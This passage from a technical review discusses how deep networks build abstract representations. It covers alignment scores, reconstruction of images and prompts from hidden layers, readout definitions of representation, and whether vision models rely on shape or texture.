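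Buckner knew that max-pooling might be unnecessary. Engineers already disagreed about it in 2018, and he claimed only that a brain-like network must somehow combine the responses of neighbouring detectors. The biology also gave him reason to be cautious. Convolutional networks go back to work by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who in 1962 distinguished simple cells in the cat's visual cortex, which respond to an edge in one place, from complex cells, which still respond when the edge shifts. They believed the two types were wired differently, but later studies found no such division in the wiring. Convolutional networks also make errors that people do not, such as confidently assigning a picture to the wrong category because of a little added noise that a person can barely see.

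Buckner therefore falls back on a broader claim, that brains and networks share a generic mechanism in which linear steps detect features and nonlinear steps provide tolerance. Transformers fit this description, but so do the shallow networks of the 1980s, which also alternated linear and nonlinear steps and which Buckner wanted to distinguish from deep ones. This broader mechanism explains less about why newer networks do better, so if pooling is optional, depth has to account for much more of the improvement.

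### What depth and nonlinearity do to concept directions

Yang and colleagues have worked out mathematically how depth contributes to abstraction, by which they mean their alignment score α and not Buckner's tolerance. They begin with a network that has one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps, and train it on objects that vary in shape and colour. Part of the difference between squares and circles is the same for red and blue objects, and part of it reverses with colour. If ν is the size of the reversing part divided by the size of the shared part (both measured as squared lengths), then

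α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

With no reversing part α is 1, and with two equal parts it is 0. Under the theory's assumptions, training ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x describes the raw inputs and ν_y the targets, meaning the outputs that the network learns to produce. In one of their simulations ν_x is 0.39 and ν_y is 0.08, which corresponds to an α of 0.44 for the inputs and 0.85 for the targets. The formula gives 0.70 for the hidden layer. Their version for deeper networks gives 0.83 with eight hidden layers, so additional layers bring the representation closer to the targets. Depth improves alignment only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. This supports the suspicion that a classifier owes much of its abstraction to the people who made the labels.

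Smaller starting weights also bring α closer to 1 during training before it falls back to its final value. With very small weights, the fall comes so late that training would normally have stopped by then. These exact results require strong assumptions, including symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal for the current hidden layer. Small convolutional networks trained on pictures of cubes and spheres still followed the predicted trends. So did recordings from macaques, in which α was higher in the inferotemporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area.

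Yang and colleagues prove, surprisingly, that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, the nonlinear step cannot improve a positive α and usually reduces it, whether that step is a rectifier or a smooth S-shaped function. Two units and the four animals from the earlier example show why. Dog and white count as +1, and cat and black as −1. The first unit computes species plus colour, and the second species minus colour.

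| Animal | Before rectification | After rectification |
|---|---|---|
| White dog | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Black dog | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| White cat | (0, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Black cat | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Before rectification, the step from cat to dog is (2,2) for both colours, so α is 1. Afterwards, the step is (2,0) for white animals and (0,2) for black ones, so α is 0, and a readout fitted to the white animals classifies the black dog as a cat. Rectification has therefore eliminated abstraction in the sense of Yang and colleagues. But it has also given the two cats the same representation, which makes the representation of cats more tolerant of colour and so more abstract in Buckner's sense.

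They tested the prediction on two large transformers by removing a nonlinear function, a smooth relative of the rectifier, from one block at a time. In DINOv3, the alignment of shape rose or stayed the same at each of the 24 layers. In Gemma 4, a language model, they removed the nonlinearity from the last block and examined 18 concepts, each the difference between two languages across 80 pairs of words such as "water" and "agua". The average α rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and α increased for every concept. Probes trained on half the pairs and tested on the other half improved from 94.4% to 95.3% on average, and got worse only for French and Spanish.

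These results don't refute Buckner's mechanism. The experimenters changed one block of a trained model and measured alignment directly after it, without checking whether the model could still perform its task. A network without any nonlinear steps would be equivalent to a single linear layer, so it could never separate categories that no straight cut separates, such as cats and dogs after the white dog's move to (1,−1). Buckner needs the nonlinear steps for this separation. The results do count against the simple view that every operation in the network makes its representations more abstract. They also have a modest practical use, since a probe may transfer slightly better without the last nonlinear step.

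### Learning to see and learning rules together

Tolerance does not help with categories whose rule continues without limit. Achille and Soatto discuss such categories as part of the signal-to-symbol barrier, the problem of connecting sensory signals with discrete symbols. They treat a concept as the set, usually infinite, of all the data in which it can appear. They show that a feed-forward network, which runs once from input to output, can only represent concepts whose data fall into a finite number of simple regions, which rules out "even number". For example, if a network receives a number as a single magnitude and has one layer of 100 rectified units, its output plotted against that number is a line with at most 100 bends. The line can cross the threshold between "even" and "odd" at most 101 times, and after the last crossing the network gives the same answer for every number.

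The result is less of a problem for image recognition, because the number of photographs of a given size is finite. It also depends on the form of the input, since a network that receives a number's decimal digits only has to check the last one. According to Achille and Soatto, transformers and recurrent networks could in principle encode any computable concept, but the training methods of 2022 could not make them do so.

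In *The Apperception Engine*, Richard Evans (2022) describes a learning system with rules built in from the start. He bases it on Kant's division between sensibility and understanding, using a neural network for the sensory side and logic for the conceptual side. On his reading of Kant, making sense of a stream of input means interpreting it as a world of lasting objects whose properties change according to general laws.

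Evans, Bošnjak and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of raw input*, describe a version that learns to perceive and to reason at the same time. The weights and activations of its neural network are all 0 or 1, so they could write the network as a logic program. A single solver can then search for the weights and the rules together. The solution must also meet conditions of unity taken from Kant. One is that relations must connect every object to every other, directly or through other objects.

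The system needs a safeguard against putting everything into one category. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with the sequence ababab, in which each a appears as 00 or 01 and each b as 10 or 11. One solution sorts the four codes into two classes and adds the rules that each class follows the other. It scores 5 points for its length, and each of the six inputs adds log₂ 2 = 1 point because two codes share its class, for a total of 11. Another solution puts all four codes into one class and needs no rules. It scores 1 point for its length and log₂ 4 = 2 points per input, for a total of 13. The system selects the solution with two classes because its total is lower.

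In a harder test, the input was a sequence of noisy images, 20 pixels square, from the puzzle game Sokoban, together with the player's action at each step. The player controls a man who pushes blocks around a grid. From one sequence of 17 steps, the system found twelve rules: four for how the man moves, four for when he is pushing a block and four for where the block goes. Evans and colleagues showed that these rules are correct for Sokoban grids of any size with any number of blocks, although they do not state when a push is impossible. Across the ten sequences in the experiment, the system predicted the remaining steps perfectly for only three, and only one of those three theories was correct for every possible grid. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, improved with more training sequences but levelled off below full accuracy.

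The Apperception Engine represents each block as the same object from one image to the next, something Quine thought similarity alone could not provide. But the researchers supplied the grid lines, the number of objects and the number of types, so the system did not have to discover how to divide the scene into things. They withheld such information only in a simpler test with strings of bits, where the scoring method found the correct segment length and number of symbols. The search is also slow, and the researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each sequence of tiny images.

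The system does clearly link categories to inference. A fact such as "the man is below the block" serves as a premise in an explicit rule, and Evans and colleagues consider it inevitable to attribute beliefs to the system. If concepts are defined by their role in reasoning, as Block defines them, there is a better case for finding them in this system than in the late layers of an image classifier, where a category may only select a label.

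## How much of the input can be recovered from deep layers?

If a late layer's activations stayed the same under every change of position, lighting and colour, nobody could use them to work out where a dog stood in a photograph or what colour its fur was. Researchers test how much of this information remains by trying to reconstruct the input from the activations. A faithful reconstruction shows that the information can be recovered, but not that it is easy to read out or that the network uses it.

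### Feature inversion

In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi published a method now called feature inversion. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced in a convolutional network, then adjusted the pixels of another image step by step until it produced nearly the same activations. The method recovered much of the photograph's appearance, even from upper layers. But the search must be repeated for every picture, and it may have no unique answer, as with the pooled codes of the six-pixel edge detector. A year later Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a decoder network to reconstruct images from activations in a single pass, and most recent work on vision follows their approach.

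Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, trained such decoders on 115,000 photographs for two vision transformers, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Both models learned to match images with captions, but SigLIP2 also learned to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and imitate its own output. The decoders for SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes. The models' training data also differed, since SigLIP learned from English captions only and SigLIP2 from captions in many languages. The researchers scored each reconstruction by how similar CLIP or SigLIP2 itself found it to the original, which is a weak measure of pixel accuracy. Still, the two models have nearly the same architecture, so the difference in reconstruction quality probably comes from what they learned to do and not from their depth.

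The same experiments showed that these features encode colour in a systematic way. The researchers paired pictures with copies in which red and blue were swapped, and fitted one matrix to turn the patch vectors of each original into those of its copy. When they applied this matrix to a picture's features and decoded the result, red and blue were swapped in the reconstruction.

A layer of this kind is also large enough to hold the whole image, so if such a network loses detail, the cause is not a lack of room. A 224 × 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values. A common size of vision transformer divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers, which also makes 150,528.

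### Representation autoencoders

The largest recent experiments come from work on image generators. Most image generators work on the compact code of an autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, turns a picture into a code and another, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, replaced the usual encoder with an existing vision model and trained only the decoder. Training minimised three penalties: the difference in pixel values between the original and the reconstruction, the difference between them according to a network that approximates human judgments of similarity, and an adversarial penalty, which is high when another network can distinguish the reconstruction from a real photograph.

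| Encoder | What it learned to do | rFID (lower is better) | Linear probe for object class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | fill in hidden parts of images | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | give matching representations to altered views of one image | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | match images with captions, among other tasks | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | reconstruct images | 0.62 | 8.0% |

Surprisingly, three models trained for other tasks reconstruct images better than SD-VAE, the standard autoencoder for image generation. This is partly because of the size of the representations. SD-VAE compresses an image of 256 × 256 pixels into 4,096 numbers, while the representation autoencoder keeps 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, which is 48 times as many as SD-VAE keeps and equal to the number of colour values in the image.

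The rest of the explanation lies in the metric. rFID, the reconstruction version of the Fréchet inception distance, scores how realistic a set of images is. A recognition network called Inception converts every original and every reconstruction into a list of features, and the score compares the statistics of the two sets. With a single feature it would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m is the average of the feature in each set and s its standard deviation. The full score does the same for many features and also takes account of their correlations. At no point does it compare a reconstruction with its own original. A decoder that returned all the originals in the wrong order would get a perfect 0.

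The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, measures fidelity to the individual picture:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

Here MSE is the average squared error of the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher PSNR is better. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report both metrics in *DecQ*. SD-VAE reaches a PSNR of 26.90 decibels, and the representation autoencoder with DINOv2 reaches only 19.13. These correspond to typical pixel errors of about 12 and 28 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. SD-VAE therefore reconstructs the input much more faithfully, although its code is far smaller.

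Even the ranking by realism is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues found that the representation autoencoder had a better rFID than SD-VAE, but Wang and colleagues found it slightly worse, at 0.69 compared with 0.61. A difference of a few hundredths is too small to take seriously, but the gap between 0.16 for MAE and about 0.5 for the other two encoders is large enough.

### What the last layer loses

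Reconstructions from the last layer of DINOv2 show the right objects in the right places, but Wang and colleagues note that background colours shift, lettering is damaged and fine texture is missing. They attribute the loss to training, which requires the model to give matching representations to altered views of the same image. The model therefore learns to respond less to whatever differs between the views, including colour and texture.

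Much of this detail is still available in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues add eight vectors that collect information from four points along the encoder and pass it to the decoder together with the last layer's output. This raises PSNR from 19.13 to 22.76 decibels without changing the encoder.

In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found an even simpler remedy. They add up the patch vectors of the last K layers and give the decoder the sum, which is no larger than a single layer's output. In DINOv3, which has 24 layers, adding up the last seven raised PSNR from 18.93 decibels, for the standard design, to 22.57, and adding up the last 23 raised it to 27.03. The 23-layer result is about as good as SD-VAE's, but that sum includes nearly all the early layers. The seven-layer result is more relevant to deep layers, since all seven are in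 the last third of the network.

Some colour information is also stored outside the patch vectors. Recent versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 have four register tokens, which are extra vectors not tied to any patch. Engineers added them because large vision transformers produced artefacts in their patch vectors when processing information about the whole image. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder on the four registers alone. The decoder's pictures have some of the right colours and textures but lack most of the objects and their arrangement.

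Giving the decoder the registers along with all the patches improved reconstruction slightly. For DINOv2, rFID fell from 0.521 to 0.472 and PSNR rose from 19.49 to 19.73 decibels. Linear probes showed a clearer benefit. A probe on the average of the patch vectors explained 73.5% of the variation in average colour between images, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. Drexlin and colleagues claim only that the registers make colour more accessible, since the patches may contain the same information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

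They also combined the patches of one picture with the registers of another, for example the patches of a dog with the registers of a red lobster. In 19 of 20 combinations, the brightness of the reconstruction moved towards that of the picture that supplied the registers. The decoder evidently relies on the registers for properties like brightness. The decoder is a separate network with its own training, so DINOv2 itself may not use the registers this way.

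### How much does the decoder invent?

A decoder trained on a million photographs can fill in typical textures of fur, bricks and leaves where the representation does not specify them. The adversarial penalty encourages this. Suppose the representation leaves open whether a pixel is black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. Grey (0.5) minimizes the expected squared error, with an MSE of 0.25 and a PSNR of 6 decibels. But real photographs rarely have grey there, so a decoder trained to produce realistic images will pick black or white. It will be wrong half the time, for an MSE of 0.5 and a PSNR of 3 decibels. The resulting picture looks sharper but is less accurate, and a set of such pictures can still have an excellent rFID.

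Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict the next frames seen by a moving camera, using last-layer representations. In the resulting video, the number of windows on a building changed between consecutive frames. Adding together the representations from several layers reduced this flicker. The prediction model also contributed to these errors, so the changing windows may not have come from the decoder alone.

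A decoder cannot raise PSNR as easily by inventing detail, but PSNR also needs a baseline. If a picture's pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of 0.25, a uniform grey rectangle of the right brightness gets 12 decibels. The 19 decibels from the last layer of DINOv2 would be only 7 above that baseline.

Decoders can also make a representation seem to contain less information than it does. When Singh and colleagues trained the decoder for the seven-layer sum on more images, PSNR rose from 22.58 to 24.18 decibels. The encoder had not changed, so the representation must already have contained the information needed for this improvement. Limited training data may also partly explain the poor reconstruction of lettering, because the standard decoders are trained on ImageNet, which consists of photographs of objects and contains little text.

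### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Text allows a stricter test, because a reconstructed token is either right or wrong. It also allowed Nikolaou and colleagues to prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states. Their proof treats the model's weights as the variable. For two fixed prompts, the distance between the final hidden states depends only on the weights, and the prompts collide for any weights that make this distance zero.

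The argument has four steps:

- Every operation in the model is analytic in the weights, which means, roughly, that a power series describes it near any point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random choice misses it with probability one.
- The distance is not zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts. If they differ at an early token, for example, an attention head that looks almost only at that token can carry the difference to the end.
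- Engineers draw the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution, so the model does not start in the thin set.
- A step of training can stretch or bend the range of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze this range into a thin set. The model therefore stays outside after any finite number of steps.

A model with a single weight θ illustrates the first step. If one prompt gives the state 3θ and another gives θ² + 2, the two coincide only at θ = 1 and θ = 2, and a random θ is neither. The argument fails for a rectifier, because the states max(0, θ) and max(0, 2θ) coincide for every negative θ, which is half of all possible values. The theorem therefore requires smooth activation functions, which Nikolaou and colleagues say modern language models have. It also assumes a finite vocabulary, a limited prompt length and exact real numbers, whereas computers round. An engineer could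 still produce collisions on purpose, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same vector. The proof does not cover vision transformers, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave as an open problem.

A one-to-one map may nevertheless be useless. Suppose one prompt produces the number 0.500 and another produces 0.501. Anyone who sees the exact number can name the prompt every time. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best strategy is to choose the nearer value, and it succeeds with probability

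Φ(0.0005 / 0.01) = Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52

which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If the two numbers were 0.1 apart, the same strategy would almost never fail. Rounding can act as noise of this kind, and a later layer that reacts only weakly to a small difference loses it in much the same way.

The size of the gaps therefore matters more than the fact that they exist. Nikolaou and colleagues measured the gaps in six language models, using about 5 billion pairs formed from 100,000 prompts. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. Part of this increase may arise because hidden states can grow in overall size from layer to layer. The researchers then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible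 next token to each and compared the results. They found no collisions among these pairs either, which numbered more than 343 billion per model.

### Recovering text in practice

SipIt, a method developed by Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers text one token at a time. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, but SipIt needs at most 20 × 50,257 attempts, or about a million, to recover one.

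In practice it needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with over an hour when trying candidates in random order. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SipIt tolerates noise smaller than half the smallest gap between candidates. In the example of 0.500 and 0.501, that limit would be 0.0005. The real gaps seem to be large enough, since SipIt also recovered all 50 short prompts it was tested on from versions of two larger models whose weights had been rounded to four bits.

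*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes a method that adjusts a continuous vector at each position until the model's hidden state matches the target, then looks for a vocabulary entry near that vector. In its basic setting, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With twice as many steps and five times as many candidates, it recovered 97.5%, so most of the earlier failures had been near misses. The errors were mostly in common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others in the vocabulary. Words with more specific content were almost always recovered correctly. SipIt made no errors on the same prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

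The theorem provides no practical way to recover the prompt from the last token's hidden state alone. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze several language models and trained decoders to rebuild the text from that vector. The decoder for a one-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token passages and 5.3% in 512-token passages. Decoders for small untrained models recovered 4.7% at the longer length, so the 5.3% is close to what a decoder might achieve by guessing common words alone.

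When Badger trained models specifically to reproduce their input, a decoder could recover over 90% of the tokens in 512-token passages from a single vector, so the vector's small size is not the main obstacle. That result came from an architecture called a masked mixer, while a transformer reached 43%. Badger attributes the poor memory of ordinary language models to their training, because predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, and training therefore does little to keep the rest in an accessible form.

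Badger concludes that these vectors contain relatively little information about the input, while Nikolaou and colleagues call them lossless. Both claims can be true because they use different standards. Badger counts a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on one current graphics processor, so a larger decoder or a longer search might change his numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues require only that each vector correspond to a single input.

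### Defining a representation by what can be read out of it

The dependence on a decoder can be made part of the definition of representation. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose that a list of activations h represents a signal s if a given readout procedure π, applied to h, returns s:

h represents s if and only if π(h) = s

The proposal responds to a problem for causal theories, which hold that an internal state represents whatever caused it. Suppose a person sees a rope on a path and reports a snake. The rope caused the brain activity, so the simplest causal theory implies that the activity represents a rope, and it cannot explain the mistake. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of causal theories, suggested that mistaken uses of a representation depend on the correct ones, but not the other way round. Onoo and colleagues instead treat the person's report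 as the readout. On their account, the activity represents a snake because the report is "snake", and it misrepresents because the true answer is "rope". They treat dreams similarly, since a decoder can read "dog" from brain activity when no dog is present.

On this definition, many different activations can represent the same input. To find out how many, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the features of 64 images and tried to recover each image by feature inversion. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, they recovered the images almost intact even when the noisy features had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. Results were similar for the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of BERT, a language model, but not for GPT-2. Recovery was less tolerant of noise in higher layers, so the experiments are better evidence for redundancy in a network's early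 layers than for recoverability from its last ones.

The definition works well for the rope, because the person's own report is a natural readout. It works less well when an experimenter supplies the decoder. If a decoder adds a window to a building, the definition implies that the encoder's activations misrepresent the building, even though the error may come entirely from the decoder. Onoo and colleagues do require that the readout be able to get things right, but this condition is weak, since two correct answers about two different signals are enough to meet it. A stricter version could accept only readouts that the system itself performs. This would bring the definition closer to the requirement, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, that the network use the information, but a reconstruction by an outside decoder would then no longer show what a network represents.

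### Do deep layers discard the sensory signal?

For language models, the literal claim that deep layers discard the input is almost surely false. But the theorem applies equally to trained models and to models with random weights, which nobody would credit with abstraction, so the fact that no two prompts produce the same representation cannot show whether a layer is close to the input or far from it. Badger's results are more informative. They suggest that the wording of a long text becomes practically impossible to recover from the last vector, though it can still be recovered from the hidden states at all positions together.

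In vision models, the evidence suggests that appearance becomes harder to recover towards the end of the network, and how much harder depends on training. The best support for this is the contrast between MAE and DINOv2. Both are transformers that turn an image into vectors of 768 numbers, but MAE was trained to predict missing pixels and keeps more pixel information. Even models trained with captions keep some very fine detail, such as the traces of JPEG compression that Ramos and colleagues detected.

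A network can arrive at an abstract representation by discarding the sensory signal, but it does not have to. The table of encoders may suggest a trade-off between keeping the picture and recognising what is in it. MAE gives the best reconstructions of the three vision models but the lowest probe accuracy, and a probe can read the object class from the code of SD-VAE, which exists only for reconstruction, just 8% of the time. But when Singh and colleagues added up 23 layers of DINOv3, reconstruction improved by 8 decibels, while the accuracy of a probe for the object class barely changed, from 85.39% to 85.24%. The network never computes this sum itself, but the result shows that one set of vectors can hold a detailed picture and still make its category easy to read.

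## Which properties of an image do vision models rely on?

A layer can represent an object's shape, texture and colour even when the network's answer depends on only one of them. Researchers test which properties matter by altering images and seeing how the answers change. Most of this work concerns shape and texture. People recognise objects mainly by shape, and many researchers assumed that convolutional networks do the same, by combining edges into whole shapes.

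### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption with images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 textures to produce 1,280 images in 16 categories. Four convolutional networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet classified the images. Ten people also saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons, after reading that there was no right or wrong answer.

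The usual score for this experiment is the shape bias:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Here n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture. Suppose a network is tested on 250 images and gives 30 shape answers, 70 texture answers and 150 that match neither. Its shape bias is 30/(30 + 70) = 0.30, because the other 150 answers are not counted.

People had a shape bias of 0.96. The networks ranged from 0.17 for VGG-16 to 0.43 for AlexNet, and ResNet-50 scored 0.22. A typical network of the time classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

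Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on a copy of ImageNet in which every picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer indicated the category, and the network's shape bias rose to 0.81. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures.

### Problems with the pictures and the score

These results became the standard account of how such networks classify images, and cue conflict became the standard test. Recent critics object to both. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that some of the texture images also contained shapes. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, the texture image showed many bottles side by side. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, so it covered more of the image than the object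 did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured how recognisable shape and texture cues are by asking 88 people to name one or the other in individual images. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore arise because people could not tell what the texture was.

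The score also measures only a network's relative sensitivity to shape and texture. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has a shape bias of 0.80, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score can therefore rise because a network has become worse at recognizing textures. When Kim and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of several networks from 32 bits to 2, the networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose while their accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

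The measured shape bias also depends on which labels the evaluation allows. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", an evaluation that allows only "cat" and "dog" records the answer as "cat". With all labels allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the shape in an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 0.16 with all labels and 0.40 with the restricted set.

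Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark of 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries. The benchmark scores shape and texture separately by how high the network ranks the correct label among all labels, so second place earns 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. By this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, which is almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. But the researchers selected categories that one cue identifies especially well, so the result may not hold for categories such as cats and chairs.

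### Why preference differs from reliance

A network's reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when that cue is missing. Even a perfect cue-conflict test would measure only preference, meaning which cue the network follows when two cues disagree, and ordinary photographs seldom contain such conflicts.

A network can favor texture when texture and shape conflict, yet rely mostly on shape to classify ordinary photographs. Suppose a network gives a category 2 points if the shape matches and 3 points if the texture matches, then picks the category with the most points. It classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, so its shape bias is 0. Suppose it then classifies ten ordinary photographs of animals. The shape is visible in all ten, but the texture is visible in only one because the other nine animals are far away. If an experimenter removes the texture, the network still classifies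 all ten correctly, but if the experimenter removes the shape instead, it classifies only one correctly.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much models rely on shape, texture and colour by suppressing one at a time in 800 photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid mainly affects the overall outline (global shape), and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the parts (local shape). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each model and the human group kept.

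| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

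Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The 6 × 6 shuffle is good evidence that the networks don't use texture alone. It leaves the texture intact within each square, which is about 37 pixels wide, so a network that used only texture should still have classified most pictures correctly. However, Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates straight edges not found in natural photographs, which may have caused errors.

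The two rows for ResNet-50 show that a modern training procedure, with no change in architecture, raised the accuracy kept after the 6 × 6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. Subject matter also makes a difference. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, which distinguishes a field from a residential area.

### Matching the damage

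Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that these losses aren't comparable. A network may lose more accuracy after shuffling than after smoothing because shuffling does more damage to the picture. Measuring how much an operation changes edges or fine detail does not solve this, since moving a picture five pixels to the side greatly lowers the usual scores for preserved shape but leaves the object just as recognisable.

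They therefore estimate how much category information each operation destroys. A fixed formula, unrelated to the networks under test, turns every picture into a list of features describing its patterns at several scales. For the clean pictures, the researchers calculate J, the spread between the averages of the categories divided by the spread of pictures within each category. They recalculate J after the operation and define the Semantic Degradation Index as

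SDI = 1 − J_after / J_clean

If J falls from 4 to 3, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of a blur, which suppresses texture, and of a warping operation, which distorts shape, and compared the two at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under the blur than under the warping. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

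The calibration is an improvement, but it may not explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. In a pilot test at settings they had not matched for damage, four of the five networks already kept less accuracy under the blur than under the warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under the blur and 72% under the warping. A blur also softens contours. By one of their measures, the agreement between the edges of the blurred and clean pictures was only 0.57, where 1 means no change, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to lost local shape. The SDI also depends on the chosen features, which may not capture the information a network needs. Jiang and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the operations, models, pictures and features they used.

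The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, convolutional networks perform worse when images lose fine local structure, which one study classes as local shape and the other as texture. Both also found that removing colour does little harm, and that the vision transformers they tested generally withstand these changes better than the convolutional networks. The evidence supports the claim that older convolutional networks with basic training depend on local detail much more than people do, but it no longer supports the broader claim that convolutional networks rely on texture instead of shape.

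### Training on an infant's visual diet

One possible reason for this difference is that a network sees sharp, colourful pictures from the start of training, while a newborn sees a blurred, pale world. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that improved gradually, following measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25. Three properties changed with simulated age:

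- Sharpness. A blur decreased as visual acuity improved.
- Contrast. The researchers broke each picture down into wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deleted every pattern weaker than a threshold. The threshold fell with age.
- Colour. Each picture was a mixture of its grey and coloured versions. With colour sensitivity at 25% of the adult level, for example, the mixture was three quarters grey.

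On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the developmental training raised the shape bias to 0.70 and the accuracy to 65.0%. A second version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, and a third reached 0.90, within the human range. The researchers had picked the third version for its high shape bias on a smaller collection and did not readjust it for the larger one.

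Earlier work of this kind had concentrated on blur, but contrast mattered far more in these experiments. Training with the development of contrast alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for sharpness alone and 0.85 for all three properties together. According to Lu and colleagues, the strong broad patterns in a picture carry most of an object's overall structure, while the weak ones add little except texture. The network also gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers when the degradations followed their natural order than when the researchers applied them in random order. The increase in the number of shape answers partly addresses the worry about ratios.

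Lu and colleagues also tested networks without cue conflict, using abstract shapes hidden in scenes, for example in the arrangement of the scenery. The developmental network with the strongest shape bias recognised 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It also did better than ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, though newer models have since replaced both. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures in the style of paintings recognised only 14.3%, although such networks have a high shape bias. This suggests that a network can learn to ignore texture in stylised pictures without becoming good at recognising how the parts of a shape fit together.

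### Visual and semantic dimensions

Shape and texture are both visual properties, so a network that always followed shape might still group a ball with an orange rather than with a tennis racket. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied how much people and networks group objects by what they look like and how much by what they are.

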